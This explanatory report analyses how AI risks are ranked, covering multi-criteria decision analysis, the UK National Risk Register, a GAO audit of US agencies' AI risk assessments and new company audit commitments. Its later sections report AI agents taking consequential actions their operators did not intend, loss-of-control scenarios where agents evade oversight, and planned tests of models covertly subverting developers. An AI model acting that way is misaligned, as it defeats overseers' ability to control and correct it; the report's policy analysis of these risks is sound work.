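# How AI risks are ranked, and whether formal multi-criteria methods would make the ranking explicit and auditable

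## What a ranking of risks is made of

A risk ranking orders dangers by which should get attention or money first. Governments, companies and expert panels make such rankings for artificial intelligence because they cannot work on every risk at once. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) works from a catalogue of 1,725 documented AI risks, most of which earlier researchers had sorted into 24 groups. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, begins its discussion of priorities by noting that resources and public attention are limited, so somebody has to trade one risk off against another.

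People rank AI risks whether or not they write the ranking down. A safety team that spends its time testing a model for hacking skills has put cyberattacks ahead of the risks it left untested. Critics find an unwritten ranking hard to dispute because they cannot point to the step that went wrong. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Risk Assessment* that clear priorities and objectives in regulation make it easier to hold policymakers to account. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods that make priorities explicit by comparing options using stated criteria, scores and weights.

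### Size and priority

Safety standards express the size of a risk as some combination of the harm's severity and likelihood (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). Multiplying the two gives the expected harm, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of 10,000 deaths is 100 expected deaths. According to Saeri and colleagues, the international risk management standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted for likelihood and then spend in proportion to expected harm.

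That rule puts the biggest risk first, which is often wrong. Suppose one hazard will kill 1,000 people a year and nobody knows how to reduce it, while another will kill 100 and a cheap fix would save half of them. The next million pounds should probably go to the second, unless research into the first looks promising. Priority therefore also depends on tractability (how far extra effort would reduce the risk), on cost, and on who else is acting, because another team usually adds less when many are already working on the problem.

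Tractability is hard to measure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) approaches it by breaking a cyberattack into steps, estimating each step with and without help from a language model, and looking for the bottleneck where defenders would gain most. Asking experts is quicker, but the results are harder to interpret. Saeri and colleagues had their panel rate each risk twice, once under business as usual and once with practical, cost-effective countermeasures in place. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell most for risks that had started high. The experts may have thought those risks more tractable, or the ratings may simply have had further to fall, and the survey design could not distinguish between these explanations.

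### Adding up and screening out

Every ranking has the same parts, whether or not they are stated. It has a list of options and a set of criteria, which are the respects in which the options differ. Each option has a score on each criterion, and each criterion has a weight. A rule combines the scores and weights into an order. Whoever does the ranking also handles uncertainty in some way, even if only by ignoring it.

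In an invented example, an agency is considering three hazards: hospital software that miscalculates drug doses, voice-cloning fraud that leads banks to freeze accounts, and an AI-assisted attack on a regional power grid. It has a programme to tackle each hazard, and it judges the programmes by how many deaths they would prevent in a year and how many people they would spare from losing an essential service (treatment, banking, electricity) for a week or more. It scores each programme from 0 to 100 on both criteria. A score of 100 means 40 deaths prevented on the first and 100,000 people spared on the second.

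| Hazard | Deaths prevented | People spared | Score, deaths | Score, services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing software | 40 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 64 |
| Power grid | 20 | 70,000 | 50 | 70 | 58 |
| Voice fraud | 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 100 | 40 |

The totals come from the additive model, the commonest rule in MCDA:

V(a) = Σ w_j v_j(a)

Here a is an option, v_j(a) is its score on criterion j, and w_j is the weight of that criterion. The weights add up to 1. The sign Σ means adding up each weight times its score across all the criteria, which gives the option's total, V(a). The agency gave deaths a weight of 0.6 and services 0.4, so dosing software gets 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64.

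The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, bases scores for how well an option performs on evidence and input from subject experts. The weights come from the people responsible for the decision, because weights express preferences. Whose preferences should count is a separate dispute. Converting a measurement into a score also requires a preference, since equal increases in the measurement need not add equal points. In the guide's example of an emergency call service, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour earns 50 points, while going from 180 to 200 earns about 10.

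The additive model lets strength on one criterion offset weakness on another. The fraud programme scores 40 points even though it prevents no deaths. A screening rule doesn't allow this, because an option must pass every test. If the agency required at least 10 deaths prevented and at least 50,000 people spared, dosing software would fail the second test and the fraud programme would fail the first. Only the power grid, which came second on points, would pass both.

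Screening makes sense where some failure ought to be disqualifying. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Fuel savings can't compensate for exceeding that limit. The drawback is that screening rejects options that narrowly miss the threshold, so a programme that spares 49,999 people is out if the minimum is 50,000. Screening also doesn't rank the options that pass. Analysts often screen options first and then score the rest. Under the UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a 2024 supplement to the Treasury's manual on public spending, officials rate options red, amber or green and discard the reds before scoring.

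Other rules include the risk matrix, a grid that sorts risks by likelihood band and impact band. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers' safety frameworks tend to judge risks one at a time and often omit the rule for combining several risks into an overall verdict or leave it implicit.

### Weights need ranges

A weight of 0.6 on deaths means that going from 0 to 40 deaths counts one and a half times as much as going from 0 to 100,000 people losing a service. Dividing each weight by the length of its scale shows that one death counts the same as 3,750 people losing a service. The 0.6 alone doesn't mean that lives matter more than services, because its meaning depends on the lengths of both scales.

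Swing weighting gets such numbers from people without misleading them. Participants imagine an option at the worst level on every criterion and choose the criterion they would most like to swing from worst to best. That swing gets 100 points. They then rate each other swing against it, and the analyst divides every rating by the total so that the weights sum to 1. In the agency's case, deaths got 100 points and services about 67, which gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

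The UK government illustrates the need for this with the example of a family buying a car. The family may put safety near the top of their priorities, but if all the cars on their list have similar crash ratings, safety won't help them choose and should get a low weight.

Suppose the agency extends its deaths scale to 0–200, to leave room for worse hazards next year, but doesn't change the weights.

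| Hazard | Deaths scale 0–40, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Deaths scale 0–200, same weights | Deaths scale 0–200, weights reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing software | 64 | 16 | 18.8 |
| Power grid | 58 | 34 | 17.1 |
| Voice fraud | 40 | 40 | 11.8 |

The ranking reverses because the hidden exchange rate has changed. One death now counts the same as 750 people losing a service, down from 3,750. The facts about the hazards are the same, and nobody has revised an opinion about lives and services. To keep the old rate and restore the original ranking, the agency has to raise the weight on deaths to about 0.88, as in the last column.

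People do make this mistake. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* tested in two experiments whether weights grow with the range of a criterion, as they should. When the experimenters asked only how important each criterion was, the weights did not change with the range. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, lists twelve important errors in judging how much more of one objective should compensate for less of another. The Government Analysis Function tells officials that weights based on perceived importance alone are invalid.

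Good weights cannot fix an additive model that does not suit the problem. The model assumes that the trade-off between two criteria stays the same whatever the level of a third, a condition called mutual preferential independence. According to the Government Analysis Function, the practical warning sign is a participant who answers a question about preferences with "it depends". If an analyst scores the likelihood and severity of an AI risk separately and adds the scores, an impossible catastrophe still gets full marks for severity. Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by severity, so the analyst should multiply the two first and score the result.

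The inputs are also uncertain. Sensitivity analysis means recomputing the result under other plausible inputs to see whether it changes. On the agency's original scales, dosing software ranks first only if deaths have a weight above about 0.55. The power grid ranks first between roughly 0.38 and 0.55, and voice fraud ranks first below that. A press release announcing 64 points against 58 would hide how close the agency is to a different answer. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this false precision, especially when people use risk scores to compare unlike fields or to allocate resources.

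Even a sturdy total is not yet a priority, because the programmes cost different amounts. The Government Analysis Function keeps cost out of the criteria altogether and brings it in at the end. Say the dosing programme costs £8 million, the grid programme £4 million and the fraud programme £2 million, and the agency has £8 million. Points per million pounds come to 8, 14.5 and 20. Working down from the best ratio, the agency funds fraud and the grid, collects 98 points and has £2 million left over. The hazard at the top of the points table gets nothing. (The division is legitimate only if a score of zero really means no benefit. On a scale where zero marks the weakest option on the list, the ratios are meaningless.)

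### Explicit and auditable

A ranking is explicit when the people who produced it state the options, criteria and rule they used. An explicit ranking may still not be auditable, because that also requires that an outsider can check whether they followed the stated method and can reproduce the result.

The World Internet Conference's report, for example, sorts situations by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on whether harm is already occurring, how fast it is spreading and how much time is left to intervene. Consequences depend on reach, duration and reversibility. The report then assigns one of four responses, from rapid containment to routine management. But it sets no thresholds and describes its placements as qualitative comparisons, so two careful readers could put the same risk in different categories and have no way to settle who had applied the method correctly. Novelli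 and colleagues similarly criticized the draft EU AI Act for naming four risk categories without a clear method for assessing the size of a risk in a concrete case.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They published the score, the supporting quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 resulting judgements. Many of the judgements are subjective, but a reader who disagrees with one can find it and argue with it. The same method could be used to rank risks. The companies' own judgements were harder to check, because all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition.

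An auditable ranking can still be wrong, but readers can find its errors. The UK government's guidance on MCDA includes a worked example with four options. Option C scores 40 on the first criterion in the table of agreed scores, but 80 in the next two tables. With 80, option A leads C by 85 to 78.5, and a modest change of weights then puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5, which the guidance presents as a lesson in sensitivity. With 40, C scores 68.5 under the original weights and 75 under the changed ones, and A stays first in both cases. The lesson therefore depends on what looks like a copying error, which readers can find because the guidance gives every score and weight.

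### Why look at health care

Ziosi and colleagues list MCDA among the established techniques for choosing between options, but add that the suitability of these techniques for frontier AI remains largely untested. Evidence on how formal ranking works therefore has to come from fields that have tried it. One is health technology assessment (HTA), which evaluates drugs, devices and procedures to advise what a health system should pay for. HTA is an appealing model because it faces a similar problem. A cancer drug that adds a few months of life competes with a hearing aid for the same budget, and the two benefits share no natural unit (many agencies convert both into years of healthy life). Patients and manufacturers who lose out will demand reasons, so the agency has to defend its ranking in public. Even in health care, Marsh, Goetghebeur and colleagues, in their *Introduction* to a collection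 on MCDA, list open questions about which weighting methods to use, how to handle uncertainty and how to win decision-makers' support. HTA agencies can also usually score a drug from clinical trials, whereas some AI risks, including loss of control, have no comparable record.

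## The UK National Risk Register

The British government's National Risk Register places dangers ranging from dam collapses to attacks that nobody has yet attempted on one chart, although there is much less data on them than a drug trial provides. The latest edition, published on 14 July 2026, covers 95 risks. The register is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document for ministries and local emergency planners. In the Cabinet Office's press release for the new edition, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), ministers describe the register as a planning tool and not a prediction. AI has no entry of its own on the chart, although ministers warned about it throughout the autumn of 2026.

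### From scenario to chart

Each risk has a lead government department, the ministry that deals with the subject day to day. The department first writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations. In the 2026 pandemic scenario, an unknown pathogen makes up to half the population ill. A method document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) explains that without this step, officials might compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another.

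A risk's rank depends heavily on which scenario is chosen, before anyone estimates a probability. Suppose a hazard has a 20% chance of killing at least 50 people in the next five years, a 3% chance of killing at least 500 and a 0.5% chance of killing at least 5,000. A department could defend any of the three as its scenario, and each would put the hazard in a different part of the chart. The published method doesn't define "highly unlikely" numerically. The government's probability yardstick defines the phrase as 5–25%, but that can't be the meaning here, because most of the risks on the chart have a likelihood in that range or below it.

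The department then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a set period. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives this period as five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. For accidents and weather, officials use data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the target's vulnerability and convert that judgement into a percentage.

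Impact has seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The fullest public account of the scoring is in the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the previous edition. Officials score each dimension from 0 to 5 and combine the scores into one overall level. The table gives the likelihood bands and impact labels from the 2026 guide, with the 2025 edition's sample indicators for impact. (The lowest two casualty bands overlap slightly in the original.)

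| Level | Likelihood | Impact | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 25% | Catastrophic | over 1,000 | over 2,000 | tens of billions of pounds |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | billions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | hundreds of millions |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | tens of millions |
| 1 | under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | millions |

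The 2026 edition seems to have kept the same indicators. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a "moderate" risk in that edition as one with up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions.

Neither document gives the rule for combining the seven scores. The 2025 text says only that officials combine them. According to the 2026 guide, the most severe consequences drive the overall level, which suggests that the highest score decides. Using the average instead could reverse the order of two risks. A risk that scores 5 on essential services and 0 on the other six dimensions is catastrophic if the highest score decides, but its average is only 0.7. A risk that scores 4 on all seven dimensions is significant under either rule.

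If a given level is equally severe on every dimension, the bands also imply an exchange rate between lives and money. The bottom of level 1 equates one death with £1 million, while the bottom of level 5 equates about 1,000 deaths with £10 billion, or £10 million a death. The rate rises tenfold because the death bands grow about fivefold at each step while the cost bands grow tenfold. The invented agency made the same mistake when it stretched its deaths scale.

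Panels of technical and scientific experts then review each assessment, questioning the evidence, pointing out uncertainties and trying to remove inconsistencies in the impact scores. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report published on the same day as the new register, every panel has an independent chair. Officials then plot the scenario on a risk matrix with five likelihood columns and five impact rows. In the register, each risk also has its own small chart, where lines extending from a dot show how uncertain the scores are.

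### Why the chart can mislead

Matrices like this one are common in government and engineering. Cox (2008) analysed their mathematics in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under a tenth. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

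The register's own bands are enough to produce both errors. Here are three invented accidents, with impact judged by deaths alone.

| Accident | Chance in five years | Deaths | Expected deaths | Likelihood level | Impact level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 41 | 2.5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 24% | 200 | 48 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 26% | 41 | 11 | 5 | 3 |

A and B share a cell even though B is about 20 times as large. C's likelihood is just over the 25% line, so it is in a higher cell than B, even though its expected toll is less than a quarter of B's.

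Assuming the scores are right, the order of two risks is certain when one is in a higher band for both impact and likelihood. This is true of between a quarter and a third of all pairs on the 2026 matrix. In many of the other pairs, the order depends on where the risks fall within their bands, which the matrix doesn't show. The fullest cell, for moderate impact and a 1–5% likelihood, holds eleven entries.

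The impact scale loses the most detail at the top, where the highest band has no upper limit and a disaster that kills 2,000 people is rated the same as one that kills 20 million. A future pandemic and a failure of the drinking water supply share the cell for catastrophic impact and 5–25% likelihood. If a pandemic made half the British population ill, roughly 35 million people, and killed one in a thousand of them, it would cause about 35,000 deaths. Water failure reached the catastrophic level in 2026 because new analysis found much larger effects on essential services. The two risks may deserve equal attention, but their shared cell is poor evidence for it. This is a serious limitation for ranking AI risks, because much of the argument about priorities concerns harms at the far end of the top band.

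The government has a sensible reason for the shorter time window, but using two windows also makes likelihood levels inconsistent across threats. A cyberattack with a 15% chance of happening within two years gets a likelihood level of 4. If the yearly chance stays constant, that is about 33% over five years, and an accident with that five-year chance gets a 5. Readers therefore can't accurately compare the likelihood of different threats across the two windows, although the government tells them that standard scales allow accurate comparison.

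Cox found that matrices perform worst when the more severe hazards are also rarer, and that the ranking can then be worse than a random one. Reasonable worst-case scenarios tend to create that pattern, because making a scenario more extreme raises its impact and lowers its likelihood.

Practitioners still defend matrices. Talbot (2018) accepts the faults that Cox lists but argues that a matrix brings some consistency to priorities, keeps a workshop on track and presents complex data concisely. The government says its uneven bands let it show very large differences on one page. It also plans for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of power. The exact order of the risks matters less for this purpose, because resources such as backup generators are useful whatever caused the blackout.

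That defence is weaker when planners use the matrix's cells to set priorities. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), a local version with the same likelihood bands, sorts risks into four levels from low to critical. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post on Cox's proof, explains that such categories agree with a numerical ranking only if the designer follows certain rules. At a minimum, every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one. A matrix that meets this requirement can still put neighbouring risks in the wrong order.

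### What an outsider can check

The register is only partly auditable. Readers can look up the scenario for most risks, see its position on the chart and check that the position matches the published bands. The 2025 edition also lists which scores have changed since 2023. But readers can't see the seven dimension scores or the evidence for them, so they can't reproduce an overall impact level.

The government does not publish individual scores for some risks. The 2026 matrix has 73 entries for 95 risks, largely because the government merges the most sensitive ones into groups and plots the average of each group. It cites national security and commercial confidentiality, which are good reasons for withholding how an attack on a power station would work but less convincing reasons for averaging scores.

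Averaging levels can hide the most serious scenario in a group. Suppose one attack in a group would kill 5 people (level 1) and another would kill 5,000 (level 5). The average level is 3, which is moderate and corresponds to 41–200 deaths, but the average death toll is about 2,500. Averaging also hides changes in individual scenarios. When the likelihood of "conventional attacks on infrastructure" fell from 4 to 3 in 2025, the public could not tell which attacks in the group had become less likely.

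Cyberattacks are in one of these groups, so the problem affects the part of the register where AI has most influence. Infosecurity Magazine reports that three new scenarios (attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems) were each given a 5–25% likelihood and a moderate impact. The grouped entry for cyberattacks on infrastructure has the same position on the matrix, so these scores are probably the group's average. If so, nobody outside government can tell whether officials think an attack on the water supply would be worse than an attack on police computers.

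The non-malicious failure of the water supply, meanwhile, is rated catastrophic. There may be a good explanation, such as a smaller affected area in the cyberattack scenario, but the published scores don't include one. The Record noticed a similar gap in the 2023 edition, which rated cyberattacks on infrastructure as moderate as a group and a total failure of the electricity grid as catastrophic. That edition's description of the grid attack included a total failure.

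The guide also lists the country's most significant risks, and the government says it based this list on likelihood and impact. Cyberattack is on the list, with moderate impact and a likelihood of 5–25%. Entries 30b and 48 are not, although they have the same impact and a likelihood above 25%. Officials must have used some further judgement, which may well have been sound, but they did not record it in the guide.

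People don't necessarily adopt a published ranking. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from BCI, a professional body for business continuity, reports that just over 40% of organisations use national or industry risk registers to look for emerging threats. Only 3.4% of the practitioners BCI surveyed named pandemics or similar disease as a top concern for the next five to ten years, although the government puts a pandemic in the worst occupied cell of its risk matrix.

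### Critics and replies

In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee criticised the government for keeping too much of its risk assessment from the public. It also objected that officials looked only two years ahead and treated risks as separate events, when one emergency often sets off another. The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the method at the government's request and recommended exploring a risk through several scenarios and paying more attention to how risks interact.

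The government accepted a good part of this. It lengthened the window for non-malicious risks to five years, and in 2023 it published much more detail, writing in the new register's foreword that it needed to be more open than ever about risks. Progress on connected risks is harder to judge. In *National Security*, a ministerial answer to Parliament, Jarvis (2026) says policy makers are encouraged to identify linked and compound risks at every update. The public matrix still shows each risk separately, so it can't show how a single cause, such as a more capable hacking tool, could make several risks more likely at once.

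The most damaging criticism came from the Covid-19 Inquiry, whose first report, in July 2024, concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic and that officials had relied too heavily on single worst-case scenarios. Before 2023 the published pandemic scenario assumed an influenza-like illness, because the government reasoned that plans for influenza would largely suit other airborne diseases. The method gave each risk a scenario so that risks could be compared, and this worked as intended. But people also planned for that single scenario, and Covid-19 differed from it.

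Officials now use several different scenarios to assess impacts, and the Cabinet Office reports that pandemic planning covers all five routes of transmission. The matrix still shows a pandemic as a single dot, although the guide warns that the share of people falling ill could be higher or lower than 50%.

The Inquiry also wanted to end the lead-department model for emergencies that affect the whole system of government. The UK Government refused, arguing that departments have the expertise and sector relationships, and that duplicating their work at the centre would confuse responsibilities. It gave the Cabinet Office a stronger role instead. So the department that has to prepare for a risk still writes the scenario and proposes the score, and the expert panel is the main check if the department is too optimistic.

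### Where AI stands

The government treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. Chronic risks last appeared in the register in 2020 and now have a separate assessment, the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 risks under seven themes. The use and capability of AI falls under technology and cybersecurity. Officials assess chronic risks by studying possible futures and how systems interact, because they consider estimates of probability and impact less effective for continuous, widespread problems. AI therefore has no likelihood band or impact level, so it can't be ranked against risks such as flooding.

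AI affects the matrix indirectly, because departments must provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, make acute events worse. The guide's main example is cyberattack, where AI can automate the launch of attacks, speed them up and reduce the skill attackers need. But the government doesn't publish how much of any score comes from AI, so a reader who thinks officials have underestimated its effect on hacking has no figure to dispute.

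None of the risks added in July 2026 is AI itself. The press release counts seven additions, while the release and the guide between them describe eight:

- interference in democratic processes
- cyberattacks on data infrastructure
- cyberattacks on water infrastructure
- cyberattacks on police systems
- disruption of data infrastructure from other causes
- digital resilience failure, a mass outage like the one that followed a faulty CrowdStrike software update in July 2024
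- significant disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the gas transmission network

Two of the descriptions may refer to the same entry. The 2025 total was 89, and seven additions and one removal (the threat to Russian gas supplies) bring it to 95. The Cabinet Office linked the new cyberattack entries to the rapid spread and growing sophistication of AI.

The most obvious omission is loss of control, in which autonomous AI systems evade human oversight. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government keeps all risks under review and noted that AI is among the chronic risks.

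Events since then have made that answer harder to defend. In September, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) about several incidents over the summer involving AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents had taken consequential actions that their operators did not intend. OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute had each reported cases. On 12 October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers named loss of control as a risk to essential services such as hospitals and utilities. They said they would consider strengthening a cybersecurity bill to address it and look at ways to report near misses. Officials had also begun planning for a major incident involving AI agents. They warned that it could develop faster and spread more widely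 than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

By the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was warning of a dangerous tipping point. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he quoted a letter to a parliamentary committee in which the AI Security Institute said it was "highly uncertain" but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham also said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

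AI had plainly risen in the government's priorities, but no published risk score had changed. This is partly because the register came out in July, but mainly because the government treats AI as a chronic risk. It defines an acute risk as a discrete event that may need an emergency response, and in October it was preparing an emergency response to incidents with AI agents. Gradual effects on jobs or public trust belong in the chronic analysis, but a runaway agent that disables hospital systems belongs on the matrix of acute risks, alongside other causes of the same disruption. The classified assessment may already include such a scenario, but the public cannot know whether it does.

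A public entry would require a department to write the scenario and estimate its likelihood as a percentage. Neither of the government's methods for estimating likelihood fits well. One relies on past cases, and loss of control lacks the long record that storms have. The other, used for attacks, starts from the attacker's intent, which an agent that exceeds its instructions may not have in any useful sense. Experts would disagree widely about the percentage, but the register already allows wide ranges. For digital resilience failure, Infosecurity Magazine reports a likelihood from 1% to over 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. These ranges cover nine of the matrix's 25 cells.

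## An audit of seventeen US assessments of AI risk

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required the federal agencies responsible for critical infrastructure to report on AI risks in their sectors within 90 days, and every year after that. By the end of January 2024, nine agencies had sent the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) 17 assessments, covering 16 sectors, from dams to financial services, and one subsector. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the assessments in *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024).

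### Six tests

GAO's auditors drew six tests from federal guidance on risk assessment and checked them with experts, including some at DHS. An assessment fully met a test if it contained every element the auditors looked for, partly met it if it contained some, and failed it if it contained none.

| Test | What the assessment had to contain | Fully met, out of 17 | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | purpose, scope, sources, approach, assumptions | 15 | 2 partly |
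| Uses of AI | current or possible uses in the sector | 17 | none |
| Potential risks | threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood, impact | 0 | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Level of risk | a measure of both likelihood and impact | 0 | all 17 lacked one |
| Mitigations | ways to reduce the risks | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Matching | which mitigation addresses which risk | 0 | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

The agencies made good lists but did a poor job of comparing the items on them. Only one assessment gave likelihoods, and it still didn't fully meet the test on potential risks, so it must have fallen short on threats, vulnerabilities or impact. On matching defences to risks, one assessment mentioned "multiple strategies" for keeping networks reliable without saying what they were. Another listed defences against attacks that use AI but didn't link them to particular attacks.

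GAO attributes the agencies' failures to match mitigations to risks partly to the missing risk levels, but this is only half convincing. The agencies could have matched mitigations to risks without measuring the risks. For example, sprinklers are a mitigation for fire however likely a fire is. The agencies did need a measure to decide which mitigations to fund first.

### A documented method with no ranking

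Fifteen assessments fully documented their method, but none of the 17 could support a ranking by size of risk. A hypothetical assessment of the water sector might list two risks. Faulty AI control of chemical dosing would do $50 million of damage, and AI-written phishing emails that lock staff out of the billing system would cost $2 million. Dosing has the larger impact, but phishing is the bigger risk if it is more than 25 times as likely. If the assessment gives no likelihoods, readers can't tell which risk is bigger, even if it documents its sources and assumptions.

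Officials gave a reasonable excuse, that AI was changing quickly and there was little historical data on its use in these sectors. Demanding a single percentage in those circumstances invites false precision, but rough ranges would often be enough. Suppose the water officials could say only that the yearly chance is between 0.1% and 1% for the dosing failure and between 30% and 60% for the phishing attack. The expected loss would be $50,000 to $500,000 for dosing and $600,000 to $1.2 million for phishing, so phishing has the larger expected loss wherever the true chances fall within those ranges. British officials already assign likelihood bands to attacks, largely by judgement.

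An agency could also pass all six of GAO's own tests without ranking its risks, because no test covers what a mitigation costs or how much it would achieve. The tests check whether an element is present but not whether it is any good, so a likelihood estimate with no basis would have counted.

Outsiders can't check the grades either. GAO doesn't say which agency or sector each finding concerns, because the assessments may contain sensitive information. That reason is fair, but a water company can't find out whether its sector's assessment was the one that included no mitigations. Stelling and colleagues, by contrast, published the evidence for every grade they gave to AI companies.

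### Compliance and method

The agencies would have done well in a compliance audit, which checks whether people followed the stated procedure. They all submitted their assessments as the order required, and most told GAO that they had followed the guidance and template from DHS. An audit of the method, which checks whether the procedure can do its job, would have found the problem in the template. The template did not call for likelihoods, levels of risk or the matching of mitigations to risks, and these omissions correspond to the three tests that no assessment fully met.

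GAO found this because its auditors applied their own standard. That standard was arguably hard on the agencies, which had 90 days and were marked down for omitting things DHS had not requested. But GAO's only recommendation was that DHS quickly fix the guidance and share the new version with every agency, and DHS agreed.

In August 2024 the cybersecurity agency of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued a new template that had agencies match mitigations to specific uses of AI and suggested percentages or rankings for the risks. The template still did not fully cover likelihood. DHS promised further guidance by 31 March 2025, but the second round of assessments, which the guidance was meant to improve, was due at the end of January.

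President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, which removed the yearly requirement days before that deadline. In March, another order prompted a review of infrastructure policy, and DHS paused its work on a related security memorandum. In February 2026, GAO's tracking page still listed the recommendation as open, with completion expected on 31 March 2027, two years later than DHS first promised. The page entry doesn't record whether any agency wrote a second assessment. If the yearly assessments have stopped, it isn't clear what the improved guidance would be for.

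### What the companies' auditors will check

Outside auditors are now due to start work at the AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and technology executives signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. Its four layers are safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was less impressed, summing up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

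The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the White House has since published for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

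The deadline for hiring an auditor is a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor would presumably use. The standards are internal, which suggests a compliance audit, in which the company sets out what its controls should achieve and the auditor checks whether they do. None of the five dated commitments concerns how a company decides which dangers need controls. Some of that choice was made before auditors were involved, since the agreed standards include protections against unintended access to systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

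Compliance audits are still worth having, because companies do break promises, but an audit works only if the promise is specific enough to check. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, 2025) examined an earlier set of pledges, and its recommendations addressed underspecified commitments, among other problems. An auditor can't do much with a pledge to "manage serious risks", because it is almost impossible to break.

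California's frontier AI law, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, deals with priorities more directly. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law does not require an independent audit. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, but that is again a matter of compliance.

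California's legislators also did the initial screening themselves. To count as catastrophic, a single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as a cyberattack or an AI system evading control. As screening rules usually do, this one can exclude serious harms. If a chatbot contributed to 500 deaths in separate incidents, they would not meet the definition.

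### OpenAI's outside assessors

OpenAI has published the most detail about what outsiders will look at. Its plan centres on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants assessors to judge whether the evidence in a safety case is sound, as well as whether staff kept to its conditions, which takes their role beyond checking compliance. OpenAI also said that assessors should be able to challenge its assumptions and identify risks it had missed, so they could in principle question its priorities too.

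The first contracts are narrower. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length and reports that OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the accord.

Apollo will spend four months testing four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developers:

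- training did not encourage it
- strong tests do not bring it out
- models have not attempted it in internal use
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable

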